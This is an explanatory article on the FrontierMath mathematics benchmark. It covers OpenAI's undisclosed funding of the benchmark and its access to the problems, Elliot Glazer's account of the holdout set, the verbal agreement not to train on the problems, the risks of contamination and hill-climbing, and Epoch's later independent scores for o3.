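# Elliot Glazer on the FrontierMath holdout set and OpenAI's verbal agreement not to train on the problems

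## FrontierMath, its OpenAI funding and how the funding was disclosed

FrontierMath is a collection of difficult mathematics problems for measuring how well AI models reason. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies AI progress, released it in November 2024. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, paid for the work, owned the problems and could read most of the solutions. Hardly anyone outside the two organisations knew the extent of this arrangement until January 2025. By then OpenAI had announced that its new model, o3, solved about a quarter of the problems. Earlier models had solved at most one in fifty.

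Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, believed that OpenAI had reported its score accurately, but said Epoch could not vouch for it before running its own test on problems withheld from the company, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*. Epoch's safeguards against cheating were those withheld problems and a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train its models on the rest.

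### How the benchmark works

More than 60 mathematicians wrote the original problems. *FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) describes them as ranging from number theory to algebraic geometry and category theory. One published sample is to find a polynomial of degree 19 with a particular structure. A specialist typically needs hours or days to solve a problem. Timothy Gowers, a Fields Medalist, looked at some of the research-level problems and had no idea how to solve them. He placed them at a different level from those in the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school students.

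The LessWrong user 7vik wrote in *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle* that a quarter of FrontierMath's problems are at olympiad level, half are of middling difficulty, and a quarter would take an expert in the field a few weeks. These three levels are Tiers 1–3, the base set of about 300 problems. Epoch later added Tier 4, about 50 harder problems at research level.

Every FrontierMath problem has a definite answer, such as a whole number, a matrix or a symbolic expression, and a script checks the model's answer against it. In Epoch AI's current version, documented in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, the model can write and run Python code as it works. It then submits a short Python function that returns its answer, and scores 1 point if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong or missing. The model's reasoning does not count towards the score. The designers chose answers so large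 or complicated that a guess has less than a 1% chance of being right.

That defence works against guessing, but a model that has seen a problem's answer in its training data may be able to repeat it without doing any mathematics. When test problems or their answers get into the training data, which is called *contamination*, the model's score overstates its ability. FrontierMath is especially exposed in one respect, because its grader checks only the final answer, so a model that has seen just that answer can get full credit.

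FrontierMath required new, unpublished problems, which should keep a model from being tested on questions it saw in training, as Meyer (2025) explained in *‘Manipulative and disgraceful’: OpenAI’s critics seize on math benchmarking scandal*. Contributors signed non-disclosure agreements. According to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*, Tier 4 participants could discuss the problems only on the encrypted messaging app Signal, not by ordinary email, in case a language model scanned their messages and learned from them.

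Because FrontierMath's problems are private, outsiders cannot look at them and judge what a score means. In a comment collected in *All of Elliot Glazer's Comments + Replies*, Glazer questioned whether this privacy justified the roundabout efforts Epoch had to make to explain its results. David Matolcsi, replying to Glazer, preferred the olympiad approach of collecting fresh problems, testing the models once, and then publishing everything. That removes the need for long-term secrecy, but somebody has to keep writing good new problems.

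A *holdout set* is useful when a developer already has part of the test. FrontierMath's consists of the problems whose solutions Epoch keeps from OpenAI so that it can test models on them. The *shared problems* are those whose statements and solutions OpenAI has. A model that had memorised answers to the shared problems should do well on them and noticeably worse on the holdout set.

Mistakes in the answer key can also distort a score. When Epoch had a random sample of problems reviewed a second time in 2024, about one in 20 needed correcting. A later audit found errors in 42% of the problems, which Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) called small but critical. In June 2026 Epoch corrected 135 problems and removed another 12, leaving 338. Every score from the dispute of 2024 and 2025 comes from the uncorrected version.

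### Elliot Glazer

Glazer did his doctorate at Harvard under the set theorist Hugh Woodin, researching set theory and the paradoxes that follow from the axiom of choice. Epoch hired him in September 2024, soon after he finished, to work on FrontierMath. He was one of the three people who signed its public announcement, and *Don’t over-update on FrontierMath results*, a post by an employee of the European AI Office, calls him the benchmark's main developer. He therefore had firsthand knowledge of the problems, but not of what OpenAI did with its copy.

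Glazer stayed with the project after the dispute. In 2025 he moved on to Tier 4, and Epoch AI's page for a FrontierMath symposium named him as the contact for mathematical questions. The staff list in Epoch AI's *We’re a team of scientists investigating the future of AI* does not include him.

### From the first paper to the apology

The investor Nat Friedman funded a pilot of FrontierMath. Epoch then approached several possible backers before reaching a deal with OpenAI, which supplied funding and technical expertise. Epoch gave this history in late January 2025 in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, a post meant to settle the matter. The deal required Epoch to get OpenAI's permission before publicly revealing the company's role. Epoch asked for that permission before the November launch.

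The launch went ahead without any mention of OpenAI. Epoch posted the paper on 7 November 2024 and announced the benchmark on its website the next day, with the news that none of six leading models could solve more than 2% of the problems. (The web announcement now ends with thanks to OpenAI and a conflict-of-interest statement. Epoch added both later.)

On 20 December OpenAI unveiled o3 with a chart showing that it scored 25.2% on FrontierMath, against 2.0% for the best earlier model. When the European AI Office employee asked Glazer about the result the next day, he said he was shocked too and expected a model with that score to easily win a gold medal at the olympiad.

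The significance of o3's score depended on which problems it had solved, but OpenAI gave no breakdown by difficulty. 7vik pointed out that a score of 25% could come mostly from the easiest quarter of the set. A commenter replied with posts by Glazer suggesting that the solved problems were not all from that quarter, though neither of them had the actual breakdown.

The same day, Epoch posted a fifth version of its paper with one new sentence: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Secretly Funded Benchmarking Dataset Linked To o3 Model* confirmed that earlier versions had no such line. A careful reader could now tell that OpenAI had been involved, but "support" might have meant advice or computing time. The sentence did not disclose that the company owned the problems or had their solutions.

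That came out a month later, in January 2025, when a user called "meemi" posted a complaint on LessWrong, a discussion forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Meemi, whom Meyer identified as an Epoch contractor, wrote that the mathematicians had still not been told about the funding on the day of the o3 announcement. Meemi also passed on a second-hand report that OpenAI had the problems and answers and was using them to check its models. The part about access turned out to be right.

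Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, confirmed this in the comments. He wrote that OpenAI had a large fraction of the problems and solutions, except for a holdout set, and had verbally agreed not to train on them. He apologised for the secrecy. Epoch had been unable to disclose the partnership until around the launch of o3, and he thought it should have made openness towards the mathematicians a condition of the deal.

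The apology did not calm OpenAI's critics. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing sceptic of claims that human-level AI is near, told *Fortune* that the company had presented o3 in a "manipulative and disgraceful" way. He demanded that it explain its business arrangements with Epoch and what it had done with the data. Marcus had no evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems, but he complained that outsiders could not tell whether it had. Glazer's statement that Epoch could not yet vouch for the score partly supports that complaint.

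### The terms of the contract

Around 23 January, Epoch published its clarifying post, which set out for the first time who owned what. Neither organisation has released the contract, so the terms are known from Epoch's description.

- OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. It has all the statements and solutions, apart from the solutions to a 50-problem holdout set that Epoch was then still finishing.
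- Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the results.
- Epoch may not share the questions and answers with anyone else without OpenAI's written permission.
- OpenAI had also commissioned a further set of harder problems.

Epoch described the ownership as typical of commissioned work, and a company that pays for 300 problems would ordinarily expect to receive them. But this arrangement was unusual because the buyer was also one of the companies being tested, and the only one of them with a copy. OpenAI could run FrontierMath on its own models whenever it liked, while a rival such as Google or Anthropic had to rely on Epoch to run the test and could get the problems only if OpenAI agreed.

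The right to publish matters most for judging o3's score. Epoch says it can report results without OpenAI's approval, so it could publish an unflattering one. However, the restriction on sharing means a third party would need OpenAI's consent to repeat Epoch's work on the same problems, so in practice anyone who doubted OpenAI's figure had to wait for Epoch to check it.

Epoch AI has not published how much OpenAI paid for FrontierMath. Epoch's *Funders* lists OpenAI among the organisations it has worked with, for developing FrontierMath in 2024/25 and for an audit of its data in 2026, but gives no sum for either.

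### What the contributors knew

Epoch's two explanations for its silence do not quite match. Besiroglu first said the contract "specifically prevented" Epoch from disclosing both the source of the funding and OpenAI's access to the data. In the clarifying post, Epoch said that it needed permission to name OpenAI, but that nothing in the agreement stopped it from telling contributors that an AI company was paying. Epoch conceded that many of them had not known this.

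The accounts are consistent if the contract barred Epoch from naming its sponsor but let it describe the sponsor in general terms. Besiroglu had said that Epoch told some of the mathematicians, though not systematically, that it had funding from an AI lab, without naming the lab. Part of the failure to disclose was therefore Epoch's own. But Besiroglu also said that the contract forbade Epoch to reveal OpenAI's access to the solutions, and the later post did not retract that.

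Many contributors objected mainly to OpenAI's access. They had received roughly $300 to $1,000 a problem and had signed agreements to keep their work confidential. According to meemi's post, most of them believed that their work would stay private and that only Epoch would use it. Carina Hong, a mathematician who later founded the AI start-up Axiom, reported that six contributors had not known OpenAI would have exclusive access to the benchmark, according to the TechCrunch report *AI benchmarking organization criticized for waiting to disclose funding from OpenAI*.

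Hong was relaying what only six of more than 60 people had told her. She is also a critic of OpenAI. The Information reported her view that OpenAI's models may do well on mathematics exams because the company had the exam problems when it trained them. Still, her account agrees with what Epoch admitted, and there is little reason to doubt it.

Not all of the mathematicians were unaware of who was funding FrontierMath, since at least one had roughly worked it out. In a comment under 7vik's post, this contributor wrote that an industry sponsor was obvious from the beginning to anyone "reading between the lines", and that OpenAI was the natural guess. The contributor thought the project did more to advance AI, relative to making it safer, than their other research did. They drafted an email to withdraw but never sent it, and later decided that staying had been right. However, guessing the sponsor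 did not tell a contributor who would receive the solutions, and a person deciding whether to take part would want to know both.

Some mathematicians would probably have refused to contribute problems had they known of OpenAI's role. 7vik thought that some of them cared about AI safety and would not knowingly have written test material for a company racing to build more capable systems. Nobody seems to have polled them, so the number is unknown. A reply in the comments acknowledged that Epoch called FrontierMath a mathematics benchmark and not a safety project, but argued that some safety-minded contributors would still have declined had they known of OpenAI's exclusive access. Epoch describes itself as neutral on whether faster AI progress is good.

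Epoch promised to contact the contributors individually and to tell future contributors about funding and data access before they agreed to take part. It seems to have kept the second promise, since the page for the 2025 Tier 4 symposium carried a notice that OpenAI was funding FrontierMath and had access to the problems for evaluation, except for a held-out set.

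## Glazer's account of the holdout set, and who could see which problems

Around 18 January 2025, as meemi's complaint was spreading, Glazer responded on r/singularity, a Reddit forum for AI enthusiasts. He confirmed that OpenAI had funded FrontierMath and had the dataset, which it had used to test o3 itself. He said Epoch had not yet verified the 25% result. To do so, it was "currently developing a hold-out dataset" and would test the model on it without OpenAI "having any prior exposure to these problems".

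Glazer's personal opinion was that the score was "legit (i.e., they didn't train on the dataset)" and that OpenAI had no incentive to lie about its internal results. But he said Epoch could not vouch for the company before finishing its independent evaluation.

Glazer said much the same on X. He said he believed OpenAI had "been accurate with their reporting", but that Epoch could not vouch for the score "until we independently evaluate the model using the holdout set we are developing". An Effective Altruism Forum user called bruce, who was keeping a running summary of the dispute, quoted the post on 19 January.

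Glazer expressed confidence in two separate claims. On Reddit he said that OpenAI had not trained on the problems, and on X he said that it had reported its result accurately. Either claim could be true without the other, because a company could truthfully report 25% for a model that had seen the answers, or exaggerate the score of a model that had not. He offered both claims as his own judgement.

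Epoch could not certify either point. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* indicates that Epoch took no part in OpenAI's tests of o3, and that OpenAI used a 180-problem version of the benchmark from November 2024. In January 2025, Epoch had no result of its own to compare with OpenAI's.

### Whether the holdout set existed yet

Besiroglu described the holdout set differently in a LessWrong comment written within a day or so of Glazer's. He referred to an "unseen-by-OpenAI hold-out set that enables us to independently verify model capabilities". The present tense suggested that the set was finished and ready to use. He later edited the comment to clarify what OpenAI could see, but still described the set as already existing.

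Many people took him at his word. Fortune (2025) quoted the sentence on 21 January without questioning it, and The Decoder reported that Epoch had kept a separate set of problems private. One LessWrong reader asked Besiroglu whether Epoch had already tested any of OpenAI's models on the set, and what the results were.

Others noticed the conflict with Glazer's account. meemi copied Glazer's Reddit comment into the LessWrong discussion, put two of Besiroglu's sentences beneath it, and wrote that a set still in development "gives a different impression". On the Effective Altruism Forum, bruce added a note to the summary saying that the holdout set did not yet exist, though Glazer had said only that Epoch was developing it.

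A few days later, Epoch AI wrote in its clarifying post that it was "finalizing" the set. Mathematicians may well have written many of the problems by then, in which case the set Besiroglu described partly existed. But it was misleading to say that the set "enables" verification, because Epoch had not yet verified anything with it. The disputed o3 score came from a test that OpenAI had run and graded, which it could do only on problems whose answers it had.

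Besiroglu's earlier remarks about who paid for the holdout set also seem to conflict with the clarifying post. According to meemi, Besiroglu wrote on Twitter on 20 December, the day of the o3 announcement, that the set was independently funded. The clarifying post said OpenAI would own the holdout problems because it had commissioned them. meemi pointed out the discrepancy on the day the post appeared.

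Both statements could be true if the plan changed between them, or if another funder paid for problems that OpenAI had commissioned. Epoch's post mentions neither possibility, and the only other funder it names is Nat Friedman, who funded the pilot. The difference matters because OpenAI was going to receive the statement of each holdout problem, but not the solution, while a reader who heard "independently funded" would reasonably assume that OpenAI had no claim on those problems.

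### How the holdout set was meant to work

A test on the 50 holdout problems that Epoch announced in January 2025 works as follows:

1. A mathematician writes a problem for Epoch, together with a worked solution.
2. Epoch passes the statement to OpenAI and keeps the solution.
3. Epoch gives the statement to a model and checks its answer against the solution.
4. Epoch compares the model's success rate on these problems with its success rate on the shared ones.

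Withholding the solutions prevents OpenAI from training a model on them, whether on purpose or by accident. It also makes *hill-climbing* harder, which means running a benchmark repeatedly during development and keeping the changes that raise the score. A developer needs the answers to know whether the score has gone up.

However, Glazer had said on Reddit that OpenAI would have no prior exposure to the problems, and reading the statements is a form of exposure. A company that has read them knows which areas of mathematics they cover and what kind of answer they require, and can prepare for them.

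Glazer's description could still have been accurate for o3, because Epoch was finishing the holdout set a month after OpenAI announced the model. If Epoch had tested the version announced in December, there would have been little or no chance that it had trained on the new problems. But OpenAI could have the problem statements while training later models.

### The split that Epoch published

The exact numbers came out later. In the first full version of FrontierMath, Epoch AI made public 10 of the 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 2 of the 50 in Tier 4. Its 2026 post *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gave a breakdown of the remaining private problems.

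| | Tiers 1–3 | Tier 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Private problems | 290 | 48 |
| Statements OpenAI has | 290 | 28 |
| Solutions OpenAI has | 237 | 28 |
| Problems with only the solution held out | 53 | 0 |
| Problems with statement and solution held out | 0 | 20 |

Epoch thus ended up with 53 held-out problems in Tiers 1–3, three more than it had announced. OpenAI had all the problem statements in those tiers, as the January post had said it would. Epoch was stricter with Tier 4. Its earlier post, *FrontierMath Tier 4*, confirms that it held out both the problems and the solutions for the remaining 20. This was much closer to what Glazer had promised on Reddit.

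Both holdout sets are small, which limits what they can detect. Suppose that a model can honestly solve a quarter of the problems, and that the shared and held-out problems are equally hard. Its scores on the two groups will still differ somewhat by luck. The standard error of the difference, which measures how large such chance gaps tend to be, is

√(p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂)),

where p is the model's true success rate and n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of problems in the two groups. With p = 0.25 and groups of 237 and 53, this comes to about 6.6 percentage points. By the usual statistical convention, a gap has to be about twice the standard error before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so here it would have to be about 13 points. For Tier 4, with groups of 28 and 20, it would have to be about 25 points.

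A model that had memorised every shared answer would score close to 100% on the shared problems, and comparing that with its holdout score would immediately reveal the memorisation. Smaller amounts of contamination could go unnoticed. If a model that would otherwise score 25% on Tiers 1–3 had memorised one shared answer in ten, its score on the shared problems in those tiers would rise to about 32.5%, a 7.5-point gap that chance alone could easily produce.

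The split probably changed when Epoch AI revised the benchmark in June 2026. According to its page for the new version, Epoch removed five problems from Tiers 1–3 and seven from Tier 4. Epoch does not say there how many of these were held out. It says only that OpenAI has exclusive access to "a subset of the benchmark", and refers readers to a conflict-of-interest statement for details.

If Epoch has neither shared more problems with OpenAI nor added to the holdout sets, the old numbers imply that between 48 and 53 held-out problems remain in Tiers 1–3, and between 13 and 20 in Tier 4. With only 13 problems in the Tier 4 holdout, each would be worth almost 8 percentage points.

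### Romer's objection

Two days after Epoch's clarifying post, the economist Paul Romer argued in *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech* that a holdout set is an illusion if OpenAI owns the problem statements. He reasoned that a test problem is useful only if somebody can solve it, and that if Epoch could find mathematicians to solve these problems, OpenAI could pay others to do the same or pay the original authors for their solutions.

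Romer compared OpenAI to a rich schoolboy who gets the exam questions in advance and arranges plenty of help with the answers. He noted that other companies had no such opportunity.

Romer is right that OpenAI could afford it. At the rates Epoch paid its contributors, 53 solutions would cost about $16,000 to $53,000. Solving a stranger's problem is harder than writing up one's own, so the price might be several times higher, but that would still be a small sum for OpenAI.

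But OpenAI would have to cheat deliberately. Someone at the company would have to take the held-out statements, hire specialists in the right fields to solve them, and train a model on the solutions. Everyone involved would have to keep quiet. Authors who sold their own solutions would break their confidentiality agreements with Epoch.

Contamination can also happen through carelessness, such as when an engineer adds a folder of solutions to the training data without realising what is in it. Epoch's holdout set protects against that because OpenAI never receives the held-out solutions. It also makes deliberate cheating harder to hide. A company that trained only on the shared solutions would risk scoring noticeably higher on those problems than on the held-out ones, and it would need to obtain many of the held-out solutions to close the gap.

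Romer went further and predicted that OpenAI would never let Glazer assess o3 independently. He read Epoch's post as an admission of this, but in that post Epoch confirmed its right to run such tests and publish the results. Epoch later tested o3 itself. Romer was right, though, that Glazer had promised problems OpenAI had not seen and that the set Epoch announced did not fit that description.

The objection does not apply to the 20 held-out problems in Tier 4, because OpenAI did not receive their statements and so could not have given them to a hired mathematician. Romer wrote before Epoch built that set.

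Even the held-out problems are not perfectly secret, because Epoch has to send problems to a model to test it. When Epoch AI first tested OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro on Tier 4, the model was available only through OpenAI's web app, so Epoch's staff entered the problems there and graded the answers by hand. The test included the held-out problems, so their statements passed through OpenAI's computers, but their solutions did not because Epoch did the grading.

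Epoch takes this kind of leak seriously. It said it ran one model from the Chinese company DeepSeek on the servers of Fireworks, an outside hosting firm, "for data security". This was possible because DeepSeek publishes its models for others to run. OpenAI does not release its leading models that way, so Epoch has to test them on servers that OpenAI controls or has approved.

To exploit the leak, OpenAI would have to search its records for Epoch's questions and have somebody solve them. A Hacker News commenter, whom meemi quoted, had thought it "quite unlikely" that AI companies would extract test questions from their logs. During the January dispute, the commenter became less sure but still put the odds against OpenAI doing so at no less than 2 to 1, because of the risk of bad publicity, uneasy employees and the company's own privacy rules.

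## The verbal agreement not to train, and why critics found it inadequate

In the post that started the dispute, meemi wrote that they knew of no agreement that would stop OpenAI from training on FrontierMath, and had slight evidence that none existed. Besiroglu replied that Epoch had "a verbal agreement" that "these materials will not be used in model training".

That is the only known wording of the promise. Besiroglu did not say who at OpenAI made it, when, or what would happen if the company broke it. In support, he noted that OpenAI employees had publicly described FrontierMath as "strongly held out", meaning kept well out of training.

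Glazer does not appear to have commented publicly on the agreement. In the Reddit comment that Romer reproduced, he said he personally believed OpenAI had not trained on the problems, but did not mention a promise.

Neither organisation appears to have published a written version of the agreement. Epoch AI's clarifying post did not mention the ban on training, perhaps because the promise was still only oral or because Epoch thought Besiroglu had already addressed it. Epoch AI has since committed to disclosing its data access agreements with companies, which would seem to include any written ban on training.

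### Putting the promise in writing

One LessWrong commenter told Besiroglu to "get that agreement in writing" and offered an even bet that OpenAI would refuse, which makes sense only if the commenter thought a refusal more likely than not. Later in the thread, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, another commenter was shocked that Epoch had relied on a verbal agreement with OpenAI and asked whether getting it in writing was really so hard.

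A mathematician who had contributed problems replied that a written promise would not be particularly reassuring, because it was unclear how anyone could check that OpenAI had kept it. Epoch had no known right to inspect the company's training data. The next commenter agreed but still wanted the promise in writing. They thought OpenAI's willingness to sign would be a mildly interesting signal, and that a written promise would expose the company to more legal risk than "some fuzzy verbal agreement" if a whistleblower later revealed a breach.

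The legal point is fair. A spoken promise can be binding, but whoever relies on it has to prove what the other side said. Commercial contracts also often include a clause saying that the document is the whole agreement, which can make a spoken promise unenforceable. Epoch's contract with OpenAI is unpublished, so outsiders cannot tell whether it has such a clause. OpenAI also owns the problems, so it could argue that it was free to do anything with them that the contract did not forbid.

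A written agreement would also have had to define training. In *Some lessons from the OpenAI-FrontierMath debacle*, 7vik asked that future benchmarks come with a document stating whether a company may use the data to train its models, validate them during development, or only evaluate them. The need to specify these uses is probably the best reason to want the promise in writing, since even a company that intended to keep its word could not have told from Besiroglu's sentence exactly which uses it had given up.

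### Uses that are not training

A developer can benefit from a set of test problems without training on them, by hill-climbing. Its engineers could train small models with different architectures, mixes of training data and ways of rewarding good answers, then build the new model using the options that scored best on FrontierMath.

One commenter under meemi's post thought that most progress in AI capabilities came from this kind of repeated testing. If only Epoch could run FrontierMath, OpenAI would get a single score for each finished model, which would show its progress but be little help in deciding what to try next. With its own copy, OpenAI could test as many small models and half-trained versions as it liked.

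Hill-climbing can make a score misleading. Suppose that OpenAI has 20 versions of a model, each of which can honestly solve 25% of problems like those in Tiers 1–3, and that it tests them all on the 237 problems there whose solutions it has. Luck will spread their scores around 25%, with a standard deviation of

√(0.25 × 0.75 / 237),

or about 2.8 percentage points. The best of 20 such scores will on average be nearly 1.9 standard deviations above the true rate, so the winning version will score about 30%. In practice the effect would be smaller, because versions of the same model tend to solve the same problems.

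The winner would fall back to about 25% on problems not used in the selection. But the holdout set is too small to show a 5-point gap reliably.

Hill-climbing can also make a model better at mathematics. If FrontierMath helps OpenAI's engineers find a training method that works, the resulting model will do better on the holdout set too. Its score will be accurate, so no holdout set could detect that the benchmark had been used this way. The objection to this use is about fairness and safety, because OpenAI would have a development tool that its rivals lacked, and some of the mathematicians who made FrontierMath did not want to speed up AI development.

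One critic told Besiroglu that a ban on training missed "the vast majority of the concern". If Epoch meant that OpenAI would also not use the problems to improve its training process, the critic wanted Epoch to say so clearly in writing and explain why OpenAI had access at all. Epoch later told Tier 4 contributors that OpenAI had the problems for evaluation, which suggests that OpenAI was allowed to run the test but does not establish what it could do with the results.

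7vik was more worried about models that check answers. A reasoning model can try several approaches to a problem while a second model, called a *process reward model*, grades the individual steps. The reasoning model can then drop the weak attempts and pursue the promising ones. Developers can also use the grades as rewards when they train the reasoning model.

Such a grader is difficult to check on advanced mathematics, because somebody has to know which steps are right. Hard problems with expert solutions are ideal for this. OpenAI could run its grader on attempts at FrontierMath problems, compare the grades with the mathematicians' solutions, and adjust the grader until the two agreed. The improved grader could then help to train a new model that had never been given a FrontierMath problem. 7vik argued that a promise not to train would not clearly rule this out, but did not claim that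 OpenAI had done it.

Marcus, who had similar worries, told Fortune that OpenAI should disclose how far it had trained "directly or indirectly" on the materials, and whether it had used *data augmentation* on them, which means making new training examples from old ones, for instance by rewording a problem or changing its numbers. A model trained on a hundred variations of a test problem has a large advantage on the original, yet its developer could still claim, at a stretch, that it had never trained on the test. When Fortune published his remarks on 21 January, OpenAI had not yet answered the magazine's question about whether it had used FrontierMath in training o3.

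A commenter under 7vik's post doubted that any of this gave OpenAI much of an advantage, because the company could set aside some of its own training problems for testing, or hire mathematicians to write new ones without taking much longer. 7vik replied that problems taken from the training data would not work as well, but agreed that OpenAI could have hired its own mathematicians.

OpenAI could certainly have afforded to make a private problem set of its own. A rough estimate under meemi's post was that FrontierMath cost $400,000 to $2 million to make, assuming about 1,000 problems, over three times as many as OpenAI commissioned. So the copy of FrontierMath probably saved OpenAI some time and trouble but gave it nothing it couldn't have obtained elsewhere. However, a private set would not have been the benchmark on which OpenAI publicly compared itself with its rivals.

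The same defender argued that developers should be able to run the test themselves because getting the best performance out of a model can be expensive. The defender estimated that OpenAI had spent roughly $400,000 on ARC, a test made up of visual puzzles, which would be enough to pay two or three researchers at Epoch. This is a good argument for letting OpenAI run FrontierMath on a finished model, but it does not justify unlimited testing during development.

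### Training by accident

The contributor who doubted the value of a written promise also argued that people often train on test data without noticing. A developer could break its promise this way without anyone intending to.

Jason Rute, an AI researcher, wrote in *Open open benchmarks* (Ericson and Rute, 2025), a discussion among users of the proof-checking language Lean, that AI companies employ people to remove well-known benchmarks from their training data. But he was unsure whether they caught everything.

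The risk of accidental training was probably lower for FrontierMath than for most benchmarks. Public test problems get copied across the internet, but nearly all of FrontierMath was private, so the most likely source of a leak into OpenAI's training data was OpenAI's own copy. The company could have limited which employees could open the files and logged who did. Besiroglu mentioned no such precautions, though they would have done more than a promise to prevent accidents.

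### OpenAI's incentives

If nobody could check whether OpenAI had kept its promise, trust in that promise depended largely on whether the company had a reason to break it. Glazer thought OpenAI had "no incentive to lie" about its own test results. He did not explain why, but Romer took Glazer's reasoning to be that people who lie tend to get caught and then lose more in reputation than they gained.

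Romer thought this was true of science, where Glazer had trained, but not of the technology industry. In a winner-take-all market, he argued, a company's lie has to last only until it has built an unbeatable lead. Customers may want to shun the company when the truth comes out, but by then it has no competitors left for them to buy from.

Romer's argument shows that fear for its reputation will not always keep a company honest, but it is less convincing as an account of o3. OpenAI had strong competitors in January 2025, and a false score on one mathematics benchmark was unlikely to drive them out of business. OpenAI had also announced o3 before releasing it, and customers would soon be able to judge the model for themselves. A misleading score might still have impressed investors or potential employees in the meantime, and Romer's argument would be stronger if he had based it on that smaller,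 more likely gain. He offered no evidence that OpenAI had lied about o3.

OpenAI also had its own reason not to train on the problems. A company tests its models partly to find out whether its methods are working, and a model that has memorised the answers will score well even if the methods are not working. 7vik, though critical of the arrangement, doubted that OpenAI would have trained on FrontierMath, because the dataset was "too valuable" to memorise. Besiroglu likewise wrote that AI companies benefit greatly from uncontaminated tests.

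One commenter in *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI* thought o3's results were probably legitimate, since faking progress would be a very bad move for a company that could make real progress. But the commenter added that hiding the funding had also been a bad move, and OpenAI had done it anyway.

Rute thought the critics were holding OpenAI to a new standard. For years, he wrote, people had "loosely trusted" OpenAI and Google when they said they tried not to train directly on other mathematics tests, such as the widely used MATH benchmark and the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad problems. He asked why early access to FrontierMath should change that. He expected o3's result to more or less hold up under scrutiny. He acknowledged that as an AI researcher he had conflicts of interest.

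Rute was right that most benchmark scores depend on trusting the developer. But any company can obtain a public benchmark, and careful readers already allow for possible contamination. Epoch had presented FrontierMath as a way to avoid contamination, and OpenAI was the only developer with a copy. Rute was also reassured by a holdout set that OpenAI had "never seen", although Epoch had announced three days earlier that OpenAI would receive its problem statements.

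Joseph Myers, who works on Lean's mathematical library, replied to Rute that AI companies had trained on copyrighted work without permission and on their users' private data, and had ignored website owners' requests not to copy their pages. He did not accuse any particular company of doing all of this, but he thought it natural to suspect that a company with access to some data might train on it. Like Matolcsi, Myers preferred problems that organisers use only once, and he wanted them kept from the developers altogether, which would make a promise unnecessary.

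### OpenAI's account of o3

OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese posted the company's most detailed reply on X around 23 January, at about the same time as Epoch's clarifying post. According to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, he wrote that the company had not used FrontierMath "to guide the development of o1 or o3, at all". (o1 was OpenAI's previous reasoning model.) He also denied that OpenAI had trained on any data derived from FrontierMath, inspired by it or aimed at it.

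McAleese said he was extremely confident of this because OpenAI had downloaded FrontierMath for its tests long after it stopped adding to the training data, and had looked at o3's FrontierMath results only after choosing which version of the model to announce.

If this is accurate, it answers most of the objections as they apply to o3. Engineers could not have accidentally added the downloaded problems to a collection that was already closed. They also could not have used o3's FrontierMath scores to choose between versions if they saw the scores only after choosing. His denial about derived and inspired data covers the augmentation Marcus had asked about, and "at all" should cover tuning a process reward model, although he did not mention that use.

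The explanation has one small gap. McAleese dated the download only relative to the training data, and only for the copy that OpenAI used in its tests. His general denial covers the possibility that someone at the company had received some of the problems earlier for another purpose, but the order of events does not rule it out.

The timing gives his account some support. A LessWrong commenter believed that work on the problems had begun only around September 2024, and so found it plausible that they had not influenced a model announced that December.

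Outsiders still had to trust McAleese, who worked for the company whose score was in question. But he had made specific claims in public under his own name, and a colleague who knew they were false could have contradicted him. One person who asked for a written promise had also wanted a public statement of exactly how OpenAI had used the data. McAleese nearly provided one for o3, and his account was much more informative than the agreement Besiroglu had described.

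McAleese's claim prompted meemi to reconsider and write that, if the claim was right, it had been wrong and misleading to spread the rumour that OpenAI was using FrontierMath to validate its models.

### Later models

McAleese was describing what OpenAI had already done with o1 and o3, and he made no promise about later models. The timing that protected o3 could not protect those models, because OpenAI already had the problems when it began work on them.

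meemi expected OpenAI to use the problems to guide the development of those models, and based this partly on something McAleese had said in the company's defence. He had called hard, uncontaminated benchmarks "incredibly valuable". meemi could think of two main ways in which such a benchmark is valuable to a developer: it provides impressive scores for marketing, and it shows engineers which changes work. OpenAI could have had the marketing without owning the problems, so meemi suspected that it wanted them for development, and challenged readers to name an incredibly valuable use that did not guide development at all.

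This is a problem for the argument that OpenAI would protect the dataset because it was more valuable untouched. A company that wants the problems to be a reliable guide for its engineers has good reason not to train on them, but also to test its models on them repeatedly. The agreement not to train presumably still applies, since Besiroglu gave no end date. OpenAI could keep to it and still run every new version of a model on the shared problems.

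## What independent tests have shown since

On 18 April 2025, within days of OpenAI's public release of o3, Epoch published its own result for the model. Crouse (2025), in *OpenAI’s o3*, reported that it solved about 10% of the problems, well short of the 25% OpenAI had announced. OpenAI's smaller and newer o4-mini did better, at 15% to 19%.

### Why Epoch's score for o3 was lower

OpenAI's 25% was the top of a range. When the company announced o3, its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said the model got above 25% "in aggressive test-time compute settings", according to Business Ghana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower*. Test-time compute is the computing power a model uses while it answers, for instance to reason longer or try a problem many times. The December announcement also included a lower score, which Glazer put at 10% or less, about the same as Epoch's result.

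The model had also changed. Wenda Zhou, a member of OpenAI's technical staff, said the company had optimised the released o3 for cost, speed and everyday usefulness, according to Candid.Technology's *OpenAI's o3 model scores lower than initially promised*.

Epoch AI suggests two more possible reasons for the gap. OpenAI may have used a better *scaffold*, the software that gives a model its tools and manages its attempts. OpenAI also tested o3 on 180 problems, whereas Epoch used 290. The choice of problems is unlikely to explain the whole gap. The released o3 solved about 29 of Epoch's 290, and even if all 29 had been among OpenAI's 180, it would have scored only about 16% on that set.

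OpenAI also reported a much higher score than Epoch for o3-mini, another small OpenAI model. OpenAI said the model solved over 32% of the problems on the first attempt when it could use Python, but Epoch measured 11%. Both models scored roughly two and a half to three times as high in OpenAI's tests as in Epoch's. This suggests that the gap came mainly from how OpenAI ran its tests, and less from the changes to o3 between December and April.

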